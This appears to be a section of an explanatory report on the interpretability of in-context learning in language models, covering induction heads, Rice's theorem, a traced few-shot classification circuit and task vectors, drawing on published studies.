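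In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were needed for two of the games and 186 for just one, and the rest made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails without one because its code happens to use that operation. A neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors", which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". That conclusion credits the interpreter with something that belongs to the program, and ablating the heads of a language model on a single task can lead to the same error.

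Other techniques produced results that looked just as informative. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, though they didn't directly set it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes information. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although physically there is only one. Someone with the complete wiring could simulate the chip perfectly and still not be able to explain how it works.

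Jonas and Kording also describe what would count as a satisfying explanation of the chip. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, applies it to numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next. This would fully satisfy someone who wanted to understand the chip, but it doesn't describe any game, so they would still have to read the code of *Donkey Kong* to explain what happens when the game runs.

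Some of the failure comes from the experiment's design. The simulations covered only the first ten seconds of each game, which were mostly startup, and Jonas and Kording say that ablations would mean far more if one could control exactly which code the processor was executing. Researchers who study language models have this control because they write the prompt and can vary one thing in it at a time. The advantage is greatest for explicit programs, because when the network infers a program from examples, the researcher controls the examples but the network determines the rule.

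They also thought it would have helped to know what to look for. Someone who suspects that a processor contains adders can search for them. Comparing a neural network to a chip makes the network look harder to interpret in one way, because an attention head is a much larger part than a transistor and may have a function of its own. But the chip is easier to interpret in other ways, since people designed it in tidy modules.

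### What Rice's theorem rules out

Someone who understands every line of a program may still be unable to say what it will do, so an explanation can fully identify the algorithm a network is running without telling us what the result will be. For example, a simple program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, and the number climbs as high as 9,232. Mathematicians tried for decades without success to determine whether the program stops from every starting number.

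Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what algorithms can determine about the function a program computes. For any property that some computable functions have and others lack, such as returning 0 on every input, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program in a Turing-complete language and always decide correctly whether the function it computes has that property.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns 0 on every input. For any program $p$ and input $x$, we can write a new program $q$ that ignores its own input, runs $p$ on $x$, and then returns 0. If $p$ stops on $x$, then $q$ returns 0 on every input, and if $p$ runs forever, $q$ never returns anything. Applying the checker to $q$ would therefore reveal whether $p$ stops on $x$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

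The theorem applies to $\Gamma$, the Turing-complete transformer of Qiu and colleagues. All its weights are known, yet no single method can determine, for every prompt, whether $\Gamma$ would return 0 for every input that follows.

This is compatible with a good deal of successful analysis. Someone can still prove things about a particular prompt, or use a method that sometimes gives up without an answer. The theorem doesn't cover weaker languages either. In the toy language one can settle any such question from $a$ and $b$. It is also a theorem about which function a program computes, whereas interpretability researchers often want to know how. "T D D T T" and "D T T T D" compute the same function, so Rice's theorem has no bearing on telling them apart. (Some questions about method have no general solution for related reasons, such as whether a given line of a program ever runs.)

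The proof also depends on programs that may run forever. A single forward pass, which produces the next token, always finishes because it goes through a fixed number of layers, each doing a fixed amount of arithmetic for a prompt of a given length. A finite vocabulary and a limited context window allow only finitely many prompts, so one could in principle settle any question about the network's outputs by trying them all. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a single pass of a real model, or to generation with a cap on the number of tokens.

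The remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{19{,}247}$ different prompts of 4,096 tokens, which is far too many to try. Cleverer methods can do better in particular cases, but we can't expect them to always be fast, because the layers of a network can encode a logical formula. Asking whether any input makes the output "true" is then the satisfiability problem, for which no known method is fast on every formula. Such questions have answers, but we may be unable to compute them in practice, and the fourth premise is a claim about this difficulty.

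Some models send the residual stream through the same layers more than once, which slightly complicates the idea of "fixed depth". Latent.Space (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped". As long as the number of repetitions has an upper limit, each pass must still end, so Rice's theorem still doesn't apply. It would apply to a Turing-complete design with no limit on looping or memory.

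## Induction heads: finding and copying earlier patterns

Researchers have to discover how a trained language model's weights carry out a rule. Their clearest success so far is a circuit of two attention heads. On "7 3 9 7", the heads make 3 the likely next token, because 3 followed the earlier 7. On "7 5 9 7", they favour 5. The circuit doesn't store either pairing, so the prompt must supply it.

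### The circuit on a short sequence

The first head is a previous-token head. At every position it reads the token just before and writes a copy of it into the residual stream, which leaves a mark at each position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 7 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Mark (the token before) | none | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, it forms a query from the current token, 7, and compares that query with keys formed from the marks. Only position 2 has the mark 7, so the head attends to that position. The value at position 2 comes from the token itself, 3, and copying that value to position 4 raises the logit of 3.

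Suppose the match gets a score of 4 and the other three positions get 0. Position 2 then receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 3e^0} = \frac{54.6}{57.6} \approx 0.95$$

of the attention, and the others share the remaining 5 percent. A score of 4 would be much too low in a long prompt. With 1,000 positions, the matching one would get only about 5 percent, and it would need a score of nearly 10 to get back to 95.

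A single layer can't do this. The score between positions 4 and 2 would depend only on the tokens 7 and 3 and where they are, and nothing about the 3 shows that a 7 came before it. With the earlier head in place, the score has a term

$$e_t^\top \, W_Q^\top W_K \, W_O' W_V' \, e_{s-1},$$

where $e_t$ is the embedding of the current token, $e_{s-1}$ is the embedding of the token before position $s$, and the primes mark the previous-token head's matrices. The four matrices multiply out to one fixed matrix, and if that matrix gives a high value whenever the two tokens are the same, the head finds repeats of any token at all. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head changes another's keys.

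The same behaviour can come from different weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of a second method in GPT-2, which adds position information to the residual stream. In this method, the earlier head finds the previous 7 and copies its position, 1, and the later head adds one and reads position 2. Both methods output 3, so the output alone doesn't show which one the network used.

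### The induction score

To find induction heads in a large model, researchers usually look at attention patterns and not at weights. They take $N$ random tokens, repeat the list once, and measure how much each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the score as

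$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1},$$

where $a_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. In "7 3 9 7 3 9", for example, $N$ is 3, and the score is the average of $a_{4,2}$ and $a_{5,3}$. With match scores of 4 these are 0.95 and 0.93, so $I$ is 0.94. A perfect head scores 1. Bajaj and colleagues use 1,000 tokens, and a head that spread its attention evenly would score less than 0.001. Random tokens matter here because a head could do well on ordinary text by attending to words that plausibly come next.

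The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require an induction head to copy, which means raising the logit of the token it attends to.

### What Elhage and colleagues read from the weights

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in 2021 in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, and they could check much of it without running the model. They first measured how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes, by comparing the size of the product of the two heads' matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. One first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, stood out. A software bug had hidden some weaker connections. The corrected results show that two of the induction heads also use a head that reads the last several tokens, so the real circuit is a little more complicated than the one for "7 3 9 7".

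If the account is right, the matching matrix should favour equal tokens and the OV part should raise the score of whatever token the head reads. Both are again vocabulary-sized tables, so Elhage and colleagues summarised them by their eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it is scaled. Here a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. Random matrices have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, but for the induction heads the eigenvalues of both tables were mostly positive. The researchers had selected these heads for the strength of their connection to the earlier layer, which doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues.

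Positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. The matrix with rows (−1, −2) and (3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its first diagonal entry is −1, so the first token lowers its own score. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads attended as predicted.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, a safety research group, published a stricter test as a comment alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. In similar two-layer models, Redwood replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to prediction survived. For the first head, an exact previous-token pattern preserved 99 percent. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to whatever followed the current token before preserved about 65 percent. Letting the rule also match on the last two tokens raised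 this to about 75 percent, which still leaves out about a quarter of what the head's attention contributes to prediction, even in a tiny model.

### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They tracked in-context learning in 34 models, measuring how much better, in nats, each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this figure rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats early in training, and induction heads formed during the same period. Neither happened in ordinary one-layer models.

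To test whether the link was causal, the researchers also changed the architecture so that every head could blend the previous position's key into the current one, which otherwise requires a previous-token head. With this change, the jump also appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in two-layer models. They also ablated heads one at a time. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but only suggested that they account for most of it.

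There were no ablations for the large models, which had up to 13 billion weights, because ablating every head would have taken too much compute. The evidence for these models was the timing, their resemblance to small models, and a few striking heads. One induction head in the largest model helps to translate English into French by attending to the English word whose translation comes next. Another matches lines of the same kind even when the words differ, which is closer to what the *foo* and *bar* prompt requires.

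Olsson and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this evidence. Larger models have room for many other heads that work in combination, such as heads that carry a summary of the whole task, and these could form in the same window. Oddly, the measure ends up at about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger one is far better at few-shot tasks. The jump also seems to be a less complete explanation when a model has to work out which task the examples represent. Minegishi et al., in *Beyond Induction Heads*, found that training then goes through several phases, with a different circuit in each.

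Bajaj and colleagues later found causal evidence in larger models for the narrower claim about copying. They gave models of 7 to 9 billion weights a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one from the middle, and measured the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed it in the list. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, that probability fell from 0.42 percent with the top-scoring induction head removed to 0.02 percent with the top 100 removed. Removing random heads usually raised it. The Llama model barely favoured the next word even with no heads removed, so having induction heads doesn't guarantee that a model will repeat a list.

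### How training builds the circuit

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs on lists of item–label pairs. For example, the correct answer after "7 3, 2 9, 7" is 3. They rewrote the weight matrices so that rows and columns correspond to tokens and positions rather than arbitrary directions in the residual stream. In this form, each layer has one dominant diagonal of large entries. The first layer's diagonal links each position to the one before it, and the second's links the current token to identical tokens that the first layer has fetched. Apart from some noise, these two diagonals make up the whole network and determine its output for every possible prompt.

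To study how the circuit arises, they simplified the network and proved that training can change its weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments only three of the 19 mattered:

- $\alpha$, how strongly each label attends to the item before it
- $\beta$, how strongly the final item attends to the label whose item matches
- $\gamma$, how strongly the network outputs the label it has fetched

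The network learns $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the reverse of the order in which it uses them. An untrained head averages everything in the context, and that average includes the right label, so learning $\gamma$ helps from the start. Once the network has learned $\gamma$, learning $\beta$ also helps, because even an untrained first layer passes along a faint trace of each label's item. After both are learned, training strongly favors learning $\alpha$, which follows quickly. With $N$ pairs in the context, learning $\gamma$ takes time proportional to $N$ and learning the full circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$, so the full circuit takes about four times as long to learn when the number of pairs doubles.

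The proofs assume that all weights start at zero and that every training step uses the entire data distribution. The timing result also assumes that only the three quantities can change. A language model has thousands of heads learning other things at the same time. But the result still explains how a gradual procedure such as gradient descent can produce a sudden jump when each part is of little use until the others are present.

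### When the last token is not enough

A rule that looks only at the current token fails when that token has had several different successors. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this problem by shuffling together repeated chunks such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after c is a in the second chunk and b in the third, so the model has to keep track of which chunk it is in.

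Qwen models of 0.5 to 3 billion weights learned to predict such sequences from the prompt. Their early induction heads attended about equally to all the past successors, but some later heads attended to those from the right kind of chunk. The same happens in English. One text mentioned San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ended "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". One of the later heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco".

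When the researchers ablated all the induction heads, the two smaller models fell to chance and the largest did much worse than before, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. They traced the ability to choose between successors to heads that gather information about the preceding tokens. When they removed one of these heads from the 1.5-billion-weight model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors, but mostly to the wrong ones. The rule in the weights is therefore closer to "find the place where the recent context looked most like this, and copy what came next". It is still a general rule, because the chunks were made of random tokens in arrangements the models had never seen.

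### A high score does not show that a head is needed

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads by changing the training data. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on ordinary text, and trained others for the same number of steps with snippets mixed in, each a list of 20 random tokens written twice. In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier in the network. The snippets didn't reliably improve the models' performance on few-shot tasks. At 1 billion weights, the model trained only on ordinary text did best on a set of simple tasks such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

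Sabry and Belz then ablated the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer, and for comparison the same number of random heads. These are the relative changes in accuracy on the simple tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads removed | Ordinary text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
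| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that the models trained on ordinary text depend more on their top induction heads, and that the snippets produced extra heads that can substitute for one another. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest. The measurements are noisy, since removing random heads improved one model by 17 percent. Subtracting the effect of random heads also reverses the order at 0.5 billion weights, with a loss of about 10 points for ordinary text and 14 with snippets. There is better evidence for the more general point that a head's induction score, which measures what it does on repeated random tokens, doesn't show whether the model needs it for a given task. That requires an ablation on the task itself. The top induction scores were close to 1 in the 0.5-billion-weight models and well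 below 0.5 in the largest ones, yet removing the top heads reduced the largest models' performance more.

### The dispute over graph tracing

The hardest test of how much induction heads explain is a task that seems to need a more sophisticated mechanism. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid and took a random walk between neighbouring words. Llama-3.1-8B was given only the list of words visited. After enough steps, it assigned most of its probability to neighbours of the current word.

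Park and colleagues also averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions. The plot looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. Because this pattern formed shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, they proposed that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this lets it do the task. If so, the network would build and use a map in its activations, and researchers would have to find that map to describe the computation.

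*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler account. Every step of the walk goes to a neighbour on the grid, so any word that has followed "apple" before is a correct answer when "apple" appears again. An induction circuit can therefore do the task by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word after it, without using the grid's layout.

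The picture of the grid may be a side effect of the previous-token heads, which add something of the preceding word to each activation. Over a long walk, the average activation for "apple" becomes a mixture of "apple" and its neighbours. Suppose every word starts as a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and we add to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. Two adjacent words in the middle of the grid then have a dot product of 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, because each now contains a quarter of the other. Two diagonally adjacent words in the middle have a dot product of 2/16 = 1/8, from the two neighbours they share, and words more than two steps apart have 0. Words that are close on the grid now have similar vectors, even though no step inferred the layout. Arditi did this with 16 random vectors, and one round of mixing was enough for the grid to appear in the plot.

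Arditi also ablated attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 of them. Removing the top 32 induction heads lowered accuracy substantially but left the grid in the plot. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads disrupted the grid and stopped accuracy from improving with more context. Removing 32 random heads did little harm.

The first of these results is the most damaging to Park and colleagues' account, because the model became much worse at the task even though the map was still there. The map alone therefore isn't enough to do the task well, though it may still help. The second ablation can't show whether it does, because it breaks both the map and the induction circuit. Accuracy also kept rising with context after the top induction heads were removed, which might be due to weaker induction heads or to some other mechanism. Previous-token heads work from the first few words, so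 simple mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to emerge.

Another way to test whether a model uses the map is to give it a task that requires one. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), researchers had models read a random walk and then use what they had learned about the layout, either immediately or after intervening instructions. The models struggled, even though their activations reflected the layout. A cleaner test of the walk itself would look at neighbours that the walk has never visited consecutively, because a model with a usable map could suggest a step between them, but a circuit that recalls pairs can't.

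Current evidence suggests that models trace graphs mainly with induction circuits, possibly helped by a real representation of the graph. To the extent that they use induction circuits, we can tell what they are computing without decoding their activations. If the walk has gone from "apple" to "bird" six times and to "house" four times, an ideal induction circuit would give "bird" a probability of 60 percent and "house" 40 percent, which we can calculate by counting the transitions in the prompt. The weights contain the rule for copying what came next, and the prompt determines what is copied.

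## A few-shot classification circuit traced from examples to answer

An induction head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token doesn't help classify a sentence that hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. In the *foo* and *bar* prompt, the unlabelled last line shares no words with the cold soup line, so a model has to match the two lines as complaints before it can copy *bar*.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) outlines how Llama 3 and Falcon models might classify a sentence from labeled examples. In this outline, the model condenses each example sentence into the token just before its label (such as a colon), merges that summary into the label token, and later matches the new sentence to labels with similar summaries. Ablations gave the outline mixed support. Llama 3 8B classified 68.6 percent of sentences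 correctly with four examples and 50.7 percent with none. Stopping the last position from reading the labels lowered accuracy by about 10 points, but blocking the merging step lowered it by only about 3. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) gives a related account of Gemma-2 2B, in which earlier examples first shape how the model represents later ones. Neither paper established which attention heads pass what information to which other heads.

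Gao and Gao traced those connections in three pretrained models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The two classes differ in topic, sentiment, language, or whether the sentences are questions or statements. In some prompts the "sentences" are nonsense words that differ only in their endings. They built pairs of prompts whose tokens are identical except in one span, and patched activations from one prompt into the other. They chose each set of heads using one batch of prompts and retested it on a fresh batch.

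### What the label tokens hold

Exchanging *foo* and *bar* throughout a prompt changes Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduces the full change. The same would be true of any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and the difference can reach other positions only through those keys and values.

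Narrower patches show that the label's identity reaches the answer through the values. Patching only the values in layers 21 to 29 accounts for 86 percent of the effect. In the eight heads that attend most selectively to the right labels, patching the values has an effect of −2.16 nats, while patching the keys has an effect of +0.56 nats, which is in the wrong direction.

Next, Gao and Gao left the labels alone and replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that *foo* followed a complaint. In prompts with six examples, this moved the answer by −2.87 nats. Patching only the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for −2.35 of that, although the label tokens are the same in both prompts. Information about the sentence must therefore have moved into the label's residual stream. This time the effect runs through the keys. For the same eight heads, the keys carry −0.55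 and the values +0.10. The paper's text attributes the −2.35 to keys, but its table lists keys and values together, so only the eight-head result separates them. Substituting a different sentence of the same class and length moved the answer by only +0.08, with an interval that includes zero.

Each label token thus holds a key that encodes the class of the preceding sentence and a value that encodes the label itself. About twenty "writer" heads in layers 10 to 23 supply the key by attending from the label back to the words of its sentence. This may explain why the merging step looked so unimportant in Cho and colleagues' experiments, which blocked only the path from the colon, so the label could still get information directly from the sentence.

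*Task Schema and Binding* (2025) makes a different distinction, between the kind of answer a task calls for, such as foods or sports, and the particular pairing, such as Tim with basketball. In OPT-1.3B, patching late MLP layers changed the kind of answer in every trial, while patching the residual stream transferred the pairing in 62 percent of trials.

### Matching the new sentence

Two attention heads in layers 22 and 23 of Qwen supply much of the information about the new sentence's class at the final arrow, where the model produces its answer. When Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of these heads with those from a prompt whose last sentence belonged to the other class, the answer moved by −0.53 nats, 40 percent of the effect of changing the sentence itself. Patching random pairs of heads moved it by less than 0.05 nats.

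About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers then compare this class with the keys and copy the values where they match. Suppose the prompt has $N$ examples, $n$ of them in the new sentence's class. A reader gives each matching label a score of $L$ and each other label 0. The first token of the prompt gets a score of $S$, and all remaining tokens together contribute $r$ to the softmax total. The share of attention on matching labels is then

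$$m = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + r + e^{S}}.$$

The formula includes the first token because it serves as an attention sink, a position that receives these heads' surplus attention. If $L = 2$, $r = 5$ and $e^S = 10$, then $m$ is $44.3/65.3 \approx 0.68$ with six matches among twelve examples, and about 0.37 with two.

The formula is just the softmax with its terms grouped, so the empirical test is whether a head keeps the same constants when the prompt changes. On twelve-example prompts with two to six classes, one set of constants per head fitted 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama to within 0.1. The same constants gave median errors of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama on prompts with a single example per class.

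The formulas failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had decided beforehand that the median error should stay below 0.07, but it was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama. For more than nine heads in ten, the formula predicted too much attention to the matching labels. A head seems to give these labels a roughly fixed share of its attention, so adding examples splits that share among more labels. One Qwen head gave matching labels 18 percent of its attention when there were six of them and 19 percent when there were nine. The researchers don't know why this happens, and their most exact description of the lookup holds for only one prompt length.

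Separate experiments support the idea that the prompt's labels determine the set of possible answers. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave four models descriptions of animals labelled with five nonsense words. The models put 42 to 67 percent of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2 percent on "dog", the sensible answer.

### The gate

Qwen retrieves the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 percent with two, and 96 percent with six. Part of the improvement comes from a signal that some label has appeared more than once. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of itself. Heads in layers 20 to 23 pool the resulting signal at the final arrow, where it changes the readers' queries so that the first token scores lower.

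In the formula, the signal lowers $S$. If removing it raises $S$ by 3 nats, $e^S$ rises from 10 to about 200, and the share on matching labels drops from 0.68 to 0.17. A change of 3 nats is realistic. In three strong readers, when Gao and Gao added the signal to prompts in which no label repeats, the first token's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels. A random direction of the same size changed it by at most 0.2 nats.

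This part of the circuit is only partly explained. Ablating the sixteen repeat detectors removes only about half of the difference in the signal between prompts with and without repeats, and the source of the other half is unknown. Only a quarter to a third of the signal's effect on the answer travels through the queries of the twenty readers tested. Llama's gate is also much weaker than Qwen's. Llama produces a label on 67 percent of prompts without repeats, compared with 10 percent for Qwen. Ablating the repeat detectors changes the signal in all three models, but the answer changes as predicted only in Qwen.

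### The brakes

Another 24 heads in Qwen push down the label that appeared most recently. Removing them raises the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads raises it by 0.22. These heads appear to offset the readers' bias towards later examples, since the model leans towards whichever label came last when they are removed. In the intact model, reordering the examples leaves the average margin unchanged, though it still shifts the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts.

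Order also matters when examples conflict. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) asked Qwen3 and Llama models to infer rules, such as an arithmetic operator, from examples that included one corrupted example. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average, and the size of the drop depended on the bad example's position. On the operator task, 81 percent of the errors that the corruption caused in Qwen3-4B matched the bad example's operator. Probes detected both operators in the middle layers, so the model had not discarded the bad example's operator there. The task differs from labelling sentences, but a model that stores example pairs separately would be vulnerable in the same way.

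### Why some steps need many heads

Qwen loses 0.74 nats when twenty readers are removed together, but no more than 0.09 when any single reader is removed. Gao and Gao attribute this to a limit on how much one head can add to the output. In Qwen, no head directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. When the class flips, 14 heads account for half of the direct change and 46 account for 80 percent. Steps that only pass a signal along inside the network can use fewer components. For example, two heads supply the new sentence's class, and three of the 72 groups of value vectors carry about half of the label's identity.

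The argument explains the heads that write the answer better than it explains the readers. Most of the readers' influence is indirect, since only about a third of what they collect goes straight to the logits and later heads and MLPs pass on the rest. Output strength also doesn't fully explain what the readers contribute. On one set of prompts, removing seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three still left it 0.46 nats below normal. Multiplying their output by eight gave a worse result, so the removed heads evidently carry something that these three lack.

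Liu found a similar pattern in Pythia-1B, using prompts whose examples all had the same misleading label. Patching four heads from a normal prompt undid 88 percent of the damage, but ablating the heads that most promoted the misleading label didn't stop the error, so a few heads can be enough to change an answer without any of them being necessary.

Names like "reader" and "brake" describe only what heads do on these prompts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) found that in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, a head's behavior on general text rarely matches what one narrow task suggests.

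Gao and Gao also tested whether the named heads are enough by themselves. They replaced the output of every other head at the final arrow with an average or with its output on another prompt. Keeping 79 heads preserved about 60 percent of the margin. Keeping 189 of the 1,152 heads more than doubled the original margin, because many of the replaced heads normally reduce it. The 189 heads can therefore do the task, but they don't closely reproduce the full model's behavior. The test left all earlier positions unchanged, so it covers how the model reads the stored pairs but not how it constructs them.

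### Building the circuit and training it from scratch

Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer, attention-only transformer by hand to check that the parts would work together. It has writers, a repeat detector, a pooling head and readers. With repeated labels, its margin is 0.83 nats. Without repeats, two thirds of the readers' attention goes to the first token and the margin is 0.24 nats. Adding the gate signal raises that margin to 0.73. The design works, but a hand-built model can't show whether training would produce it.

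They therefore trained small transformers with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three words that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes, and the labels changed with every prompt. In all six runs, the network learned to store and read pairs, and one or two readers were enough. None of the networks developed a gate. The examples always determined the right answer, whether or not labels repeated, so withholding an answer would not have improved performance.

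In a third version, prompts without repeated labels had a random answer that appeared nowhere in the examples, so copying a label was a mistake. Four of five runs learned this task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 without. Pushing the activations along the gate direction could both close and open the gate in one run, only close it in another, and only open it in a third. In the fourth, pushing either way had little more effect than a random push. So a penalty for needless copying can produce a gate. Training on ordinary text may impose such a penalty, since an arrow or a colon usually doesn't call for copying an earlier label, but nobody has tested this on a full-sized model's training data.

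### Labels that already mean something

When the labels are real words such as *animal* and *food*, the model can follow either the examples or the words' meanings, and exchanging the two labels makes these conflict. Gao and Gao separated the two influences by adding and subtracting the margins measured with the original and exchanged labels. In Qwen3-4B the examples contribute 2.87 nats and the meanings 2.52, so with exchanged labels the model barely favors the answer that matches the examples. Most of the influence of meaning lies outside the circuit.

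Across Qwen models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the margin on exchanged labels rises from −0.03 to +1.05 nats. The smallest model already has readers, brakes and a working gate, so the larger models' improvement in following the examples comes from a shift in the balance between these parts. Instruction tuning made both influences about 2.5 times stronger in Qwen3-4B and left their ratio nearly unchanged. However, the researchers tested the tuned model only on labelling, not on following instructions.

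Several of their predictions failed. They expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because recency does more harm in those prompts. After 400 training steps, the brakes were no stronger, and the model depended about three times as much on its readers. They also predicted that removing the seven heads that contribute most directly to the answer would worsen performance by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but they measured a drop of 0.16, with an interval that includes zero. The study did not cover long tasks or binding among many classes, and it used prompts with up to six classes only to test the attention formula.

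### The lookup and the stored pairs

The interpreter is the lookup procedure, which stores each example sentence's class with its label, finds the stored classes that match the new sentence, and copies their labels. The gate and the brakes are also part of the interpreter, because the weights fix them for every prompt. The program is the set of stored pairs. In the *foo* and *bar* prompt, it amounts to "complaint, *bar*" and "compliment, *foo*", each stored at several label tokens. Gao and Gao found no step in which the model fits a rule to the examples.

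The weights also limit which programs the examples can convey. Qwen never learned to sort words by their third letter or by whether a count was odd or even, however many examples the prompt contained. It doesn't represent those properties in a form the heads can use as keys. When the researchers wrote a usable key into the activations, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50 to 71 percent, so the rest of the lookup could already work.

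Most of the evidence comes from activations, but some checks used the weights. For example, 64 percent of what the two class-supplying heads write lies in directions that the readers' query matrices use for matching, compared with 4 percent for random directions. But the researchers needed activations to find those heads and the keys they match, so the weight checks confirmed a mechanism they had already found.

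Activations can also carry an inferred program into a prompt that has no examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this with two abstract patterns, ABA and ABB. The model is given the first two items and must supply the third. Without examples, it followed the ABA rule 1 percent of the time and the ABB rule 8 percent. Patching in the outputs of 16 of its 208 heads from a prompt with ten examples raised these figures to 56 and 73 percent. The prompt text was the same for both patterns, so whether the model continued with A or B depended on which examples the patched activations came from.

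## Task vectors: recognising a known task or learning a new one

Activations copied from a prompt with examples can make a model continue the ABA or ABB pattern in a prompt that has no examples. They might encode the rule, or they might only select one of several rules already in the weights. If they only select a rule, a full account of the weights would include it.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways of using examples. In task recognition, the examples show the model which task is wanted, and the model applies what training taught it about that task. In task learning, the examples supply a mapping from inputs to outputs that the weights don't contain. A model that only recognises tasks ignores which input goes with which output:

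$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Shuffling the labels among the examples would therefore not change the model's answer. When a model learns a task, its weights contain at most a method of learning, and it also needs the examples to work out the rule. With the *foo* and *bar* prompt, the model recognises the two classes and learns their labels.

Pan and colleagues separated recognition from learning by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets. When they picked labels at random from the right set, so that a glowing review might be labelled "negative", only recognition could help. The smallest GPT-3 model still scored about 10 points above chance with eight such examples, and neither larger models nor more examples improved much on that. To test learning alone, they used meaningless numbers as labels and reassigned them for every prompt. Accuracy then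 rose with both model size and the number of examples, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as with ordinary labels. Pan and colleagues caution that a model might link the new labels to concepts it already has, which would make this apparent learning an advanced form of recognition.

### Taking the task out of the prompt

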